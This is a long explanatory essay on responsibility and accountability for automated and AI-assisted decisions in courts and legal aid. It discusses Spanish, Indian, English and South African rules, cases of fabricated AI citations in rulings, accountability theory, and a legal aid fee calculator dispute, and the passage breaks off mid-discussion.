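# Who is responsible for automated decisions in courts and legal services

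## What an automated decision in justice is, and what it means to be responsible for it

Courts, legal aid bodies and legal services use software for much of their work. Some programs work out whether a person is poor enough for legal aid. Others estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, or draft a judgment for a judge to edit. In Germany, a court computer can issue a payment order without any human looking at the application. These are all examples of automated decision-making, which is the use of software output to reach, recommend or inform a decision about a person, with or without a human step. The term covers more than artificial intelligence (AI). In *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to British government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales applied it even to a computerised decision tree.

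When an automated decision is wrong, somebody may lose money, liberty or the help of a lawyer, and it is often unclear who should be held responsible. It could be the official (the judge, court officer or caseworker in whose name the decision is issued), the deploying body (the court, ministry or agency that chose to use the system), or the supplier (the organisation that designed, trained or sold it). Some philosophers and lawyers argue that for certain harms nobody can fairly be blamed. How convincing each answer seems depends a good deal on the kind of software and on what "responsible" means.

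### Calculators, scores and drafts

The simplest systems are fixed-rule calculators. A person writes the rules in advance, a programmer turns them into code, and the same inputs always give the same result. One example is the means test for civil legal aid in England and Wales. According to the government's guidance page *Civil legal aid*, an applicant's gross income must be £2,657 a month or less, then disposable income (what remains after set deductions) must be £733 or less, and then disposable capital must in most cases be £8,000 or less. People on certain benefits, such as Universal Credit, skip the income steps. Lawyers can do the calculation with the Legal Aid Agency's *Check if your client qualifies for legal aid*, an online form that shows whether the client is "likely" to qualify.

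The designer of a statistical risk score takes records of past defendants, finds which features (age, earlier convictions, missed hearings) were associated with reoffending, gives each a weight, and applies the weights to a new defendant. The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* define risk scoring as giving an individual a number or category that "purports to estimate" the probability of some future behaviour, such as a new offence or a failure to appear in court. American courts have used such scores for years. In Wisconsin, the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis in 2013 referred to his score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but told judges not to let a score determine whether an offender goes to prison.

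Generative drafting tools produce new text in reply to a user's instructions. Spain's judicial governing council, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, reported in its *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) that the authorities in charge of court administration were developing several projects that use AI to prepare draft judgments, one of them for the commercial courts. Judges may use only the tools that those authorities or the council give them.

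These differences matter because "the software got it wrong" means something different for each kind of system. A calculator's result can be checked by hand against the rules. If a defendant with a 20% risk score reoffends, the score may still have been sound, since one in five such people were expected to. Unless the inputs were wrong, an error in the score can be detected only by comparing the forecast and actual rates across many defendants. A draft judgment can contain errors of fact, law or reasoning, and it may cite a nonexistent precedent as fluently as a real one.

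### Where the human stands

Systems also differ in how much a human does before their output takes effect. Spain draws the clearest legal line. Royal Decree-law 6/2023 (consolidated text in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023) defines an "automated" court act as one that a suitably programmed system produces without needing human intervention in each case. The decree limits such acts to simple steps that need no legal interpretation, such as numbering the pages of a file, sending a finished case to the archive, or declaring that a judgment has become final. Courts must also be able to trace these acts, reverse them, and do the same work by hand.

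Under the same decree, an act is "assisted" when the system generates a full or partial draft that may support a ruling. The draft has no force until the competent judge, prosecutor or court officer validates the final text "under their responsibility". The system may produce a draft only when the user wants one, and the user must be free to rewrite all of it. People usually call this second category decision support, meaning software output that a human is expected to weigh before deciding.

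Full automation here tends to go with simple software. *Una cartografía de las actuaciones procesales automatizadas* (2026), a Spanish legal study, argues that the decree's automated acts cover only deterministic, rule-based programs and leave AI out. The best-established automated court procedure in Europe, the German order for payment, is also rule-based and doesn't use AI. A creditor files a claim for money, and the court's computer checks the form of the application without examining whether the debt exists. If the form is correct, the court issues the order. The debtor then has two weeks to object, without having to give reasons. If the debtor doesn't respond, the creditor can apply for an order that bailiffs will enforce. According to *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024), from the state statistical office of Baden-Württemberg, the local court in Stuttgart has dealt with about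 30 million of these cases automatically since 1982, and more than 20 million enforcement orders have followed. The human check is left to the debtor, who has to notice an unfounded claim and object in time.

Lawyers often describe these arrangements by the human's place in a "loop". A human "in the loop" takes each decision with the software as an aid. If the human is "out of the loop", no person takes the decisions. Sales adds a human "over the loop", who supervises the whole system but takes no part in individual cases. The last two arrangements raise a problem in British public law. When Parliament gives a decision to a particular official, that official may not hand it to someone else, and a power to delegate to a human does not obviously extend to a machine.

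Having a human in the loop does not settle whether an automated decision is lawful. Where a statute gives an official discretion, Sales suggests that using software may be lawful if the official can show meaningful oversight and not "just a token gesture", has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. How often reviewers would pass this demanding test is an empirical question.

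### The people behind an outcome

Every output depends on a chain of people. A rule-maker, usually a legislature or a minister, decides who is entitled to what. A buyer in the organization that will use the system chooses it and sets the terms. A designer turns the rules into code, or picks the data and trains a model. Someone supplies the facts of the case. An operator keeps the system running and up to date. An official issues the decision, and a reviewer checks the output before it takes effect or after a complaint.

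One person or organisation may hold several of these places. In Germany's payment procedure, the state holds nearly all of them, while creditors supply the facts. According to the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg, a coordinating office in that state's justice ministry looks after the procedure, an IT centre at the higher regional court in Stuttgart writes the programs, and a unit at the court in Hagen, in a different state, handles day-to-day maintenance.

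English legal aid divides the work differently. The client's own lawyer assesses the client's means for early advice and some tribunal work, while the Legal Aid Agency does so for most representation in court. So the same "likely" on the screen may lead to a decision by either a private lawyer or a government caseworker.

Problems can start with the operator, whose role is easy to overlook. The Legal Aid Agency withdrew an earlier calculator for lawyers because staff could no longer update it when the eligibility rules changed, according to *Civil news*, the agency's notice to legal aid providers. UKAuthority's *Legal Aid Agency unveils eligibility assessment tool* dates the removal to late 2021. Such a calculator can be correct when delivered and wrong a year later, even though neither the minister who changed the rule nor the programmer who coded the old one made a mistake. The agency also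 gave lawyers a spreadsheet that its own caseworkers use. The accompanying notice, *Civil financial eligibility tool*, warned that the results were only as accurate as the information entered, which puts part of the burden on whoever enters the figures.

With AI the chain gets longer, since one firm may train a model, another may build a product on it, and a court may then use the product. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the user at the end may not hear of a risk. Firms further up the chain may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk may come from two components working together and so appear only once the system is in use. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adds that each firm tends to take responsibility for its own component and may ignore harm elsewhere. According to *No One to Blame* (2026),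 the same thing happens inside a single organisation when several teams or levels of management share a task. Political theorists use the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of blaming anyone when many people each contributed a little to a harm.

### What "responsible" can mean

Responsibility for automated decisions is hard to assign partly because people use the word "responsibility" to mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished many of these meanings in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), and his distinctions are still useful.

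Causal responsibility means only that someone or something helped to bring about an outcome. A power cut, for example, can be causally responsible for a missed deadline. Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a post. A court clerk is responsible for the case list whether or not anything goes wrong. Moral responsibility for a harm, in the sense used here, means deserving blame for it. Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. The law sometimes imposes liability on people who did nothing blameworthy, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's negligence.

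A person can have almost any combination of these kinds of responsibility, so stating only that the judge is responsible doesn't make clear which kinds are meant. The Spanish council's instruction gives judges "full and exclusive" *responsabilidad* for their rulings, whether or not they used AI. This plainly assigns a role, but leaves open whether a judge also deserves blame for every error in a draft or must pay for it.

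Philosophers usually trace the conditions for blame to Aristotle, who held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that force and ignorance can each excuse. The control condition is that the person could have acted differently in a way that mattered. A formal power to change the outcome is weak evidence of this if the person lacked the time, information or standing to use it. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what was likely to result. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who had a duty to find out and could easily have done so. For example, a programmer who never tested the code is not excused by not knowing about a bug that an hour's testing would have revealed.

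The philosophers' two conditions, knowledge and control, come in degrees and depend on the type of system. The designer of a calculator can in principle know what it will do with every possible applicant. Sales points out that with AI that learns from data, even well-informed humans cannot predict the outcome. The designer of such a system knows less about any single error, but still knows that errors will happen and often roughly how many. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes to divide responsibility along a supply chain by each actor's knowledge and control, the same two conditions, and also by their contribution and capacity to prevent harm, while still holding the final user responsible. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harm seems to call for blame and nobody meets both conditions.

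Accountability is a separate concept. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives the most useful definition, which treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify what they did. The forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If any of these elements is missing, Bovens does not count the relation as accountability.

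Scholars dispute the last element, since some think explaining and debating are enough. Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely handing over information. But he avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone and are still good at getting things put right.

A ministry that publishes the source code of its court software is transparent, but it is accountable only if some particular body can question it about that code and act on the answers. Accountability also does not depend on blame. A forum can call on an official to explain even if the official did nothing wrong, and an official who is to blame may never be called before one. More than one actor can be accountable for the same system. *Computer Says No* (2021), a study of how organisations use decision support, discusses the idea of a "networked account",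 in which the people who build and use a system each explain their own part, some to colleagues and some to outsiders.

Bovens also notes that Spanish, German, French and several other languages have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from "responsibility". The *responsabilidad* in the Spanish instruction could therefore mean either, or both. The English term is ambiguous too, because people also use "accountable" to praise an official who behaves openly and well, as Bovens describes in *Two Concepts of Accountability*. In what follows, "accountability" always means the relation with a forum.

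### An invented case: the missing child allowance

In this invented example, a country gives legal aid to people whose monthly income, after allowances, is 700 or less. An applicant earns 1,450 and has allowances of 800, including 200 for a child. The software leaves out the child allowance.

| | Income | Allowances deducted | Result | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct calculation | 1,450 | 800 | 650 | Qualifies |
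| Software | 1,450 | 600 | 850 | Refused |

A caseworker who has four minutes for each file confirms the refusal.

The bug is hard to spot because it adds 200 to the figure of everyone who should get the child allowance but changes the result only for those whose correct figure is above 500 and no higher than 700. A poorer parent with a correct figure of 400 comes out at 600 and still qualifies. A richer one, at 900, comes out at 1,100 but would have been refused anyway. If the legal aid board tried the software on a few very poor made-up families before buying it, and checked only whether each one qualified, every test would pass.

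Here is the chain, with a few more invented details about who knew what. The caseworker appears in it twice, as the official who issues the refusal and as the reviewer of the software's output.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-maker (ministry) | That the rules include a child allowance; nothing about the code | Could have published worked examples for suppliers to test against |
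| Buyer (manager at the legal aid board) | That the tests passed, and that caseworkers have four minutes per file | Could have tested the figures as well as the verdicts, or allowed more time |
| Designer (programmer at the supplier) | Had the full rules to hand; did not notice the omission | Could have added the allowance, or checked the code against the rules line by line |
| Data supplier (the applicant) | That there is a child, and said so on the form; not how the software does the sum | Nothing before the decision, having given correct facts |
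| Operator (the board's IT team) | That the system was running normally; had records of every calculation | Could have compared a sample of results with sums done by hand |
| Official and reviewer (the caseworker) | Saw 850 and a refusal on the screen; had the form, with the child on it, in the file | Had the power to overturn the refusal, but needed to redo the sum to see why |

Many people share causal responsibility for a decision like this. The applicant would have had a lawyer if the designer had coded the allowance, the manager had ordered better tests, or the caseworker had redone the calculation. The applicant's correct answers were also necessary for the outcome, so causation alone is a poor guide to blame.

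The caseworker is the hardest to judge on control and knowledge. The caseworker could have reversed the outcome with one decision, and the fact that mattered was in the file. But the Legal Aid Agency estimates that its real online checker normally takes about five minutes just to fill in, and longer if the client's finances are complicated. A caseworker with four minutes could not have done even that for every file. Sales's three conditions for discretionary decisions point to a similar conclusion, although a means test involves no discretion. The caseworker had the authority to change the result, and probably the competence, but not the time to consider all the relevant data.

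The manager who set the four minutes had more control over that than the caseworker did, and over every file at once. The manager did not know about the bug, but that is an excuse only if a careful buyer would not have tested the figures. A careful buyer probably would have, since the arithmetic is simple and the rules are public. The designer had the full rules and so has the weakest claim to ignorance, but never saw this applicant's file and had no say in how closely anyone would check the output.

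Accountability is divided differently. Suppose the caseworker answers to a team leader at the board, while the designer answers to an employer, which answers to the board under a contract. If the applicant appeals, the caseworker can explain why they confirmed the refusal but not why the software deducted only 600. The designer could explain the deduction but does not have to explain anything to the applicant or the body that hears the appeal.

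## The case for holding the judge or official responsible

The simplest answer is that whoever issues a decision should be responsible for it, and courts have mostly taken this view when writing rules about AI. That person is the caseworker in the invented legal aid case and the judge in a courtroom. The argument works better for judges, mainly because they have more say over how they do their work.

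### One name, and the power to refuse

Clerks, lawyers and software may all contribute to a judgment, but it is issued in a judge's name, so the losing party can complain without first finding out which firm trained a model or which manager bought it. This matters a lot when many people contributed to an error, because making one person responsible in advance stops them all from blaming each other.

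The judge also makes the final decision. A draft has no effect until the judge adopts it, and the judge is free to reject it. How strongly this supports holding the judge responsible depends on the software. Looking up a case that a drafting tool has cited takes a few minutes, so a judge who signs a judgment full of invented cases could easily have caught them. A judge who receives a risk score can ignore it, but can't tell from the bench whether it is accurate.

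Lord Sales's point that officials may not hand their decisions to someone else without authority applies more strongly to judges. Judge Opperman wrote a separate opinion on the subject in the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), an appeal about where two children of divorced parents should go to school. She found no reported case from the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or the United States in which a judge had expressly handed the reasoning or the outcome to generative AI. She took the guidance for judges in those countries to rule this out because the law gives judicial power to human judges, they cannot pass on their duty to reason, litigants are entitled to a human judge, and nobody could properly hold a judge to account for a machine's reasoning.

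In South Africa the argument is also constitutional, because section 34 of the constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court. Opperman wrote that she would have found a breach of that right and of the judge's oath of office if she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker.

Besides deciding cases, judges have a duty to give reasons. They must explain to the parties and the public why a case came out as it did, and having to write the explanation makes arbitrary decisions harder. Reasons serve these purposes only if they are the judge's own and other people can check them. "Names of non-existent cases are not law," Opperman wrote, because a reader has to be able to find the law and test it. A fluent text that the judge did not think through may adequately justify the result yet have played no part in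 why the judge reached it.

Another argument is that excusing officials for bad decisions because software misled them would reward them for not checking its output. The excuse would be most useful to those who had checked least, since an official who had read the cited cases would have known the citations were wrong.

### India's draft regulation 8

The Supreme Court of India's AI committee has put this position into a draft rule, in its *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*, published for comment on 3 June 2026. Under regulation 8, accountability for any decision an officer makes with AI's help "shall rest exclusively upon such officer". The officer may not avoid accountability for a "palpably incorrect, illegal, or harmful" decision by pointing to the system's output. The officer also may not plead that the system was a black box (its user cannot follow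 how it works) or that it hallucinated (produced something plausible but false).

The word "palpably" makes the draft unclear about subtle errors. An invented case is a palpable error as soon as someone looks for it, but a summary that slightly slants the evidence may not be, so an officer might be able to blame the software for it.

A bigger difficulty is that regulation 8 also weakens the duty that would make it fair to hold the officer accountable. Officers must treat AI output as advisory and take reasonable care to verify it before they use it. But the responsible officer can waive their own duty to verify "for reasons to be recorded in writing", and the draft doesn't list acceptable reasons. Waiving it would still be risky, because the officer would remain accountable for the result and the written record would help anyone who investigated later.

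The draft makes a further exception for tools that courts use only for administrative work. If the AI Secretariat, the staff who support a court's AI committee, has certified such a tool as reliable, every use of it counts as verified and nobody has to check the individual output. The draft's definition of administrative work includes examining new filings for defects, computing fees and issuing summonses. A claimant whose filing the court wrongly rejects may run out of time to sue. As regulation 8 is worded, the registry officer who relied on the certified tool would be exclusively accountable for that rejection, even though the Secretariat had already decided that no check was necessary.

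"Exclusively" is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the draft. Under the draft's definition, a firm that builds or adapts a system for a court under contract "remains accountable" for the system's performance and accuracy throughout its life. Courts must document lines of accountability for each system, and their contracts must divide liability between court and supplier. The most sensible reading is probably that only the officer is responsible for the decision, while others are responsible for the tool, but the draft would be clearer if the drafters stated this.

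"Accountability" here does not necessarily include paying compensation either. India's Judges (Protection) Act 1985 bars most civil and criminal proceedings against judges over their judicial acts, and regulation 54 gives other laws precedence where the regulations conflict with them.

The regulations take effect in the Supreme Court only when the Chief Justice of India sets a date, and in each High Court and the courts below it only when that court's chief justice does so. They could apply in one state but not in its neighbour. The committee extended the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reported that an association of Supreme Court lawyers had urged caution. In late November 2026, an article in the Hindi newspaper Jagran on how AI is changing Indian courts still described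 the rules as a draft.

### Guidance for judges in England and South Africa

England and Wales have guidance instead of regulations. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". They must check anything an AI tool provides before relying on it, with no equivalent of the Indian waiver. They must also always read the underlying documents themselves. The judiciary lists summarising long texts as a potentially useful task for AI, but does not recommend using it for legal analysis or for research that turns up new information the judge cannot verify independently. The guidance also covers clerks and judicial assistants, and judges should discuss with their staff how they use AI tools.

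The English and Indian approaches differ most on disclosure. English judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. The Supreme Court of India's draft would require courts to tell the parties when an AI tool materially assists with case management, document analysis or judicial administration in a way that may affect their proceedings. The English position has some logic, since judges have never had to disclose their clerks' work either. But nobody can question a judge about a tool they don't know the judge used. In practice, the English judge's personal responsibility therefore depends heavily on the mistake being visible in the text, and a subtly bad summary, unlike an invented case, is not.

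In October 2026 the same body added a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Under the statement, courts will adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making", with strict safeguards and robust testing. It is for senior judges who work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on training, pilots and governance. It therefore concerns the choice of tools rather than their use by individual judges, which the 2025 guidance covers. The judiciary evidently thinks that holding judges personally responsible for how they use AI is not enough.

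The judge who made the statement is Sir Colin Birss. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) describes him as the incoming Master of the Rolls, one of the most senior judicial posts in England. Birss disclosed in 2023 that he had used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law while writing a judgment. Opperman considers this acceptable because Birss used the tool for a summary, made the decision himself and remained responsible for checking the text.

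South African judges had no national guidelines of their own on AI when Opperman wrote, but the Johannesburg court warns acting judges during their induction not to rely on AI for citations or case summaries. Acting judges are temporary appointees, often from legal practice. Anyone who had heard that warning would find it hard to plead ignorance.

### Invented precedents in signed rulings

Judges have already issued rulings with errors of this kind. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges had to take back decisions after lawyers noticed false quotations and other mistakes. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a shareholders' suit against CorMedix, a drug company. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education.

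Both judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Charles Grassley released in October 2025. According to Neals, a law school intern used ChatGPT for research without permission and against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. In both cases the text reached the public docket before the usual review.

Each letter traced the false material to a junior staff member, who in Neals's chambers had broken a rule. Knowing who caused the error doesn't settle who should answer for it. An intern has no power to decide a lawsuit. The judge decides what staff may do, who checks their work and when a ruling is ready to be issued, and a judge's staff is small enough to supervise closely. Both judges responded by changing those arrangements. Neals put his previously spoken ban on AI in writing, and Wingate began requiring a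 second clerk's review and printed copies of every cited case.

The Indian case is more troubling because the errors survived an appeal. *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), a Supreme Court of India case, began when a bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed a loan. The tribunal agreed in August 2024, relying on six precedents. Three of the citations did not exist. The other three led to real judgments, one of them under the wrong name, but none contained the paragraphs the tribunal attributed to them. A year later the appellate tribunal repeated all six case names and upheld the order.

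False citations usually reach courts through lawyers, but the bank filed an affidavit stating that its lawyers had never cited these cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. Opperman thinks an invented authority is more serious when it comes from a judge than from a lawyer, because no opponent can check it before the judgment takes effect. In this case, the appeal judges also failed to notice that the authorities were invented.

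Courts disagree about what should happen to such a ruling. The Supreme Court of India held that it is "no decision in the eyes of the law" if even "an iota" of invented material entered the decision-making, whether or not it affected the result. The court set aside both tribunals' orders and sent the case back to Mumbai to start again, without deciding who was right about the guarantee. According to Supreme Today's *When AI Fakes Fooled a Court*, the Andhra Pradesh High Court had earlier that year upheld a trial court's order on the merits, even though it confirmed that four precedents in the order were AI fabrications.

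The South African court also let the order stand. In *FJL v TGO* an acting judge had ordered that the children stay at their private school while their father tried to appeal. Opperman listed a dozen discrepancies in the judgment, including wrong citations and passages credited to the wrong case. The judgment relied in five paragraphs on "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", which does not exist. It also credited a junior advocate with some of the false references, although lawyers on both sides agreed that she had supplied none of them. The other two judges on the panel thought the order correct and declined to discuss AI. Opperman considered AI the most plausible explanation for the "Lubbe" case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She decided the question afresh, using real law, and reached the same result.

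The Indian rule is a strong deterrent, and it spares the losing party having to prove that a fake case made a difference. But it harms the winning party. The bank lost an order it had held for nearly two years because of research it said it had no part in. In Johannesburg, the same rule would have reopened the question of the children's school in the middle of the school year. Opperman's method seems better when the appeal court has the facts it needs, because the parties get a decision that a judge has reasoned through and don't have to start again.

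### Discipline and damages

Correcting a ruling does not discipline the judge who signed it, and courts have done less about discipline than their language suggests. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Supreme Court of India wrote that accountability must have consequences. It called an advocate's use of unverified AI precedents misconduct and a judge's reliance on fake ones "a serious lapse", then directed the Bar Council of India to set up a committee on lawyers who submit fake cases. It made no similar order about tribunal members, although the fake precedents in this case apparently came from the tribunal.

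Opperman also regarded the discrepancies as a prima facie case of misconduct, meaning enough to call for an answer, and had to work out who could demand one. South Africa's constitutional procedure for removing judges covers only permanent ones. The Judicial Conduct Committee has heard complaints about acting judges, but its authority over them becomes doubtful in practice once their appointments end. Court leaders can decline to reappoint an acting judge, though that puts no finding on record and leaves the lawyer free to keep practising. Opperman therefore sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers and keeps its power over them before, during and after their time as judges.

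She also declined to ask the acting judge for an explanation away from the parties, and left it to the council to hear him. In Bovens's terms, she wanted a forum that could ask questions and impose consequences. The council does not need to prove which tool the acting judge used, if any, because a judge has to verify the authorities in a judgment wherever they came from. This makes personal responsibility easier to enforce than a rule that depended on how the software worked.

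American judges, however, have absolute immunity from civil claims for damages over their judicial acts, even if they acted wrongly or maliciously. In August 2026, in *Phillips v. Parlade*, a federal court in Nevada dismissed a lawsuit against a state judge whom a litigant accused of relying wholly on AI to decide his case. The litigant tried to use the rule against delegation to get around the judge's immunity. He argued that if she had handed over the whole decision, she had performed no judicial act and had acted in the clear absence of jurisdiction.

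Judge Gloria Navarro rejected the argument. In the passages that the law professor Eugene Volokh quoted in Reason, she considered what kind of act the complaint was about, not how carefully the accused judge had performed it. She found the judge immune because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute arose from a case before that judge, and the litigant did not allege that anything had happened outside the judge's chambers. Navarro did not decide whether the accusation was true, so the case is not evidence that any judge has let AI decide a lawsuit. Under her ruling, though, even a judge who had done so would be immune from the litigant's claims.

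This fits the older American cases. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court gave immunity to a judge who had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. The girl had no hearing and no lawyer. The usual defence of immunity is that nearly every case has a loser, and judges who feared a lawsuit from each one would decide cases with their own savings in mind. Appeal and discipline are supposed to deal with bad judging instead. Reason's report notes that both remain available in the state courts.

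I find this defence of immunity reasonable as far as it goes.

The defence still leaves a gap, because an appeal that frees a prisoner or restores a claim doesn't compensate for the months in jail or the business that failed in the meantime. Any compensation for such losses will usually have to come from someone other than the judge.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made the best-known objection to blaming the person who signs a decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and that this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

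One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had had few chances to practise because of automation. They made serious mistakes, but explanations that blame only them leave out the people who designed a system that handed over control at such a difficult moment.

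The caseworker with four minutes per file is in a similar position, and so is the Indian registry officer with the certified tool. Both had the formal power to reject the output but no realistic chance to find out that they should. Blaming them is unfair, and it can also leave the error uncorrected. If the legal aid board disciplines the caseworker and considers the matter closed, the software will keep leaving out the child allowance.

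The black-box clause in India's regulation 8 is open to the same objection. Regulation 20 of the Supreme Court of India's draft prohibits opaque or unexplainable AI in any court process that may materially affect someone's rights or liberty, and separately prohibits risk scoring. An officer who needs the excuse that the system was a black box for a serious decision will therefore often be using a system that the court should never have approved. Refusing that excuse while holding the officer "exclusively" accountable would protect whoever approved the system.

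Defenders of personal responsibility can reply that people who hold an office must answer for what is done in its name, even when they are not personally at fault. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, though the official inquiry later did not blame the government for Argentina's decision to invade. Judges accept their office freely, swear an oath, and receive unusual power and job security in return. Since the person in front of them agreed to none of this, it seems fair that the judge should have to explain a bad ruling and help to put it right, even if a careful colleague would have made the same mistake.

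This reply answers much of Elish's objection, because she objects to misplaced blame, and a duty to explain and correct does not depend on blame. But the reply does not justify punishment. A disciplinary body should ask what a judge knew and could have done before it penalises them. Opperman was therefore right to correct the reasoning at once and leave the acting judge's conduct to a body that would hear him first.

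The reply is much weaker for caseworkers. They also took their jobs voluntarily, but they have little of a judge's independence, and taking the job did not mean agreeing to every piece of software and time limit a manager later adds. They can reasonably be expected to report what they saw and why they confirmed the result. Making them answer for the missing allowance as well would require them to explain a calculation they never had time to redo.

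Even for judges, the argument from office supports holding the person who signs the decision responsible, but it doesn't show that nobody else is. After Carrington resigned, the inquiry still examined how the rest of the government had handled the warnings. Similarly, when a judge accepts responsibility for a bad ruling, the people who chose the software, tested it, and decided how much time to allow for checking it may also be responsible.

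## The case for holding the public body responsible

In the invented legal aid case, the legal aid board, not the caseworker who confirmed the wrong refusal, had chosen the software, tested it and set the limit of four minutes a file. This is the simplest reason to hold the deploying body responsible for an automated decision, and it gets stronger as the number of files grows.

Suppose the board handles 50,000 applications a year, and 3% come from parents in the band where the missing child allowance changes the result. The software will wrongly refuse 1,500 families a year. A caseworker who handles 1,000 files a year will see about 30 of them, spread over many weeks, and each will look like an ordinary refusal. The board has a record of every calculation, so an analyst could find all 1,500 in an afternoon by searching for refused applicants with a child and a figure just over the limit.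 Only the board can correct the code, reopen the files and write to families who never complained.

The public body also keeps the savings from automation. A minister told the UK Parliament in March 2025 that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, had introduced 58 automations. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel (2025), these had handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours, or about four and a half minutes a claim. A department that keeps such savings while claimants bear the cost of errors has little financial reason to look for errors. If it has to pay for errors, it has a reason to spend some of the savings on testing. It can also afford to pay, which matters because judges are usually immune from claims for damages.

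### How discretion moves to the designers

In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky described "street-level bureaucrats", officials who deal directly with the public and have real freedom in how they apply the rules. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Bovens and Zouridis argue that automation in large Dutch agencies moved this freedom from caseworkers to the people who design the systems.

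Their main example is student grants. Officials once decided each grant personally, and sometimes badly. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. In the 1960s, officials began using computers to store data and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the rules became more detailed, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms and the computer produced the decisions. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

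The discretion remained, because somebody still had to decide what a vague term in the law meant before a programmer could code it. The designers of the grants system coded the travel expenses rules according to an interpretation that an administrative court later rejected. When a designer misreads a rule, the mistake can affect every file, rather than only those one caseworker handles.

Bovens and Zouridis think the change brought benefits, since decisions could no longer depend on whether an official saw someone arrive by car. But it also made the agencies rigid. Under the automated system introduced in 1990, Dutch prosecutors could no longer reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing.

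If designing such a system amounts to making rules, the state should answer for it as it does for its other rules. Bovens and Zouridis want parliament to review how agencies turn laws into code, and agencies to publish their decision trees. Their argument covers large agencies that apply if/then rules to thousands of cases and expressly excludes judges, so it fits a legal aid means test well but not a sentencing decision. They also assume that the designers work inside the state. When a private firm writes the software, as in the Post Office Horizon case, some of the discretion may pass to people outside it.

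### The secret fee calculator

In *R (Ames) v Lord Chancellor* (2018), the High Court in London held a public body responsible for its use of a spreadsheet. The Serious Fraud Office had charged David Ames, a property developer, with fraud over the collapse of the Harlequin Group. Ames had legal aid, but his barristers and the Legal Aid Agency could not agree on a fee.

The agency offers barristers a fixed fee for the most expensive criminal cases. The scheme began after barristers refused such work in 2014 because of a cut in rates. The Association of Costs Lawyers' *High Court rejects barristers’ challenge to LAA decision on PPE payment* (2022) describes the spreadsheet, known as the "calculator", as central to the offer. The High Court's *Johnson v Lord Chancellor* (2022), a later case about the same scheme, gives some of the calculator's assumptions: 30 seconds for each page of prosecution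 evidence, 250 hours for other preparation, and two hours for each day of the trial. A senior case manager can adjust the result if it doesn't properly reflect the case.

Ames's case was a poor fit for the calculator. The Serious Fraud Office had not seized his documents, so the defence had an enormous amount of its own material to read. The agency first offered £359,400 in September 2017, then made two higher offers that autumn and a final one of about £1.2 million in December. According to the Legal Action Group (2018), a charity that publishes on legal aid, the final offer was based on 1.3 million pages, while the defence estimated nearly 100 million. The Law Gazette (2018) reported that by November the barristers had done about 500 hours of work without legal aid in place, which the trial judge called "absurd".

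Some of the agency's figures were wrong. Speaight (2018), who represented Ames and the barristers, explained that the agency had counted 29,991 computer files as 29,991 pages. That many pages would take about 250 hours to read if the calculator allowed 30 seconds a page, as it did for prosecution evidence. If each file had ten pages, reading them at the same rate would take about 2,500 hours. The agency had also counted 40,000 pages of spreadsheets, but the correct number was more than double that. It allowed the barristers 250 hours for all work other than reading, although it had allowed the solicitors 265 hours for consultations alone, which the barristers would also have to attend.

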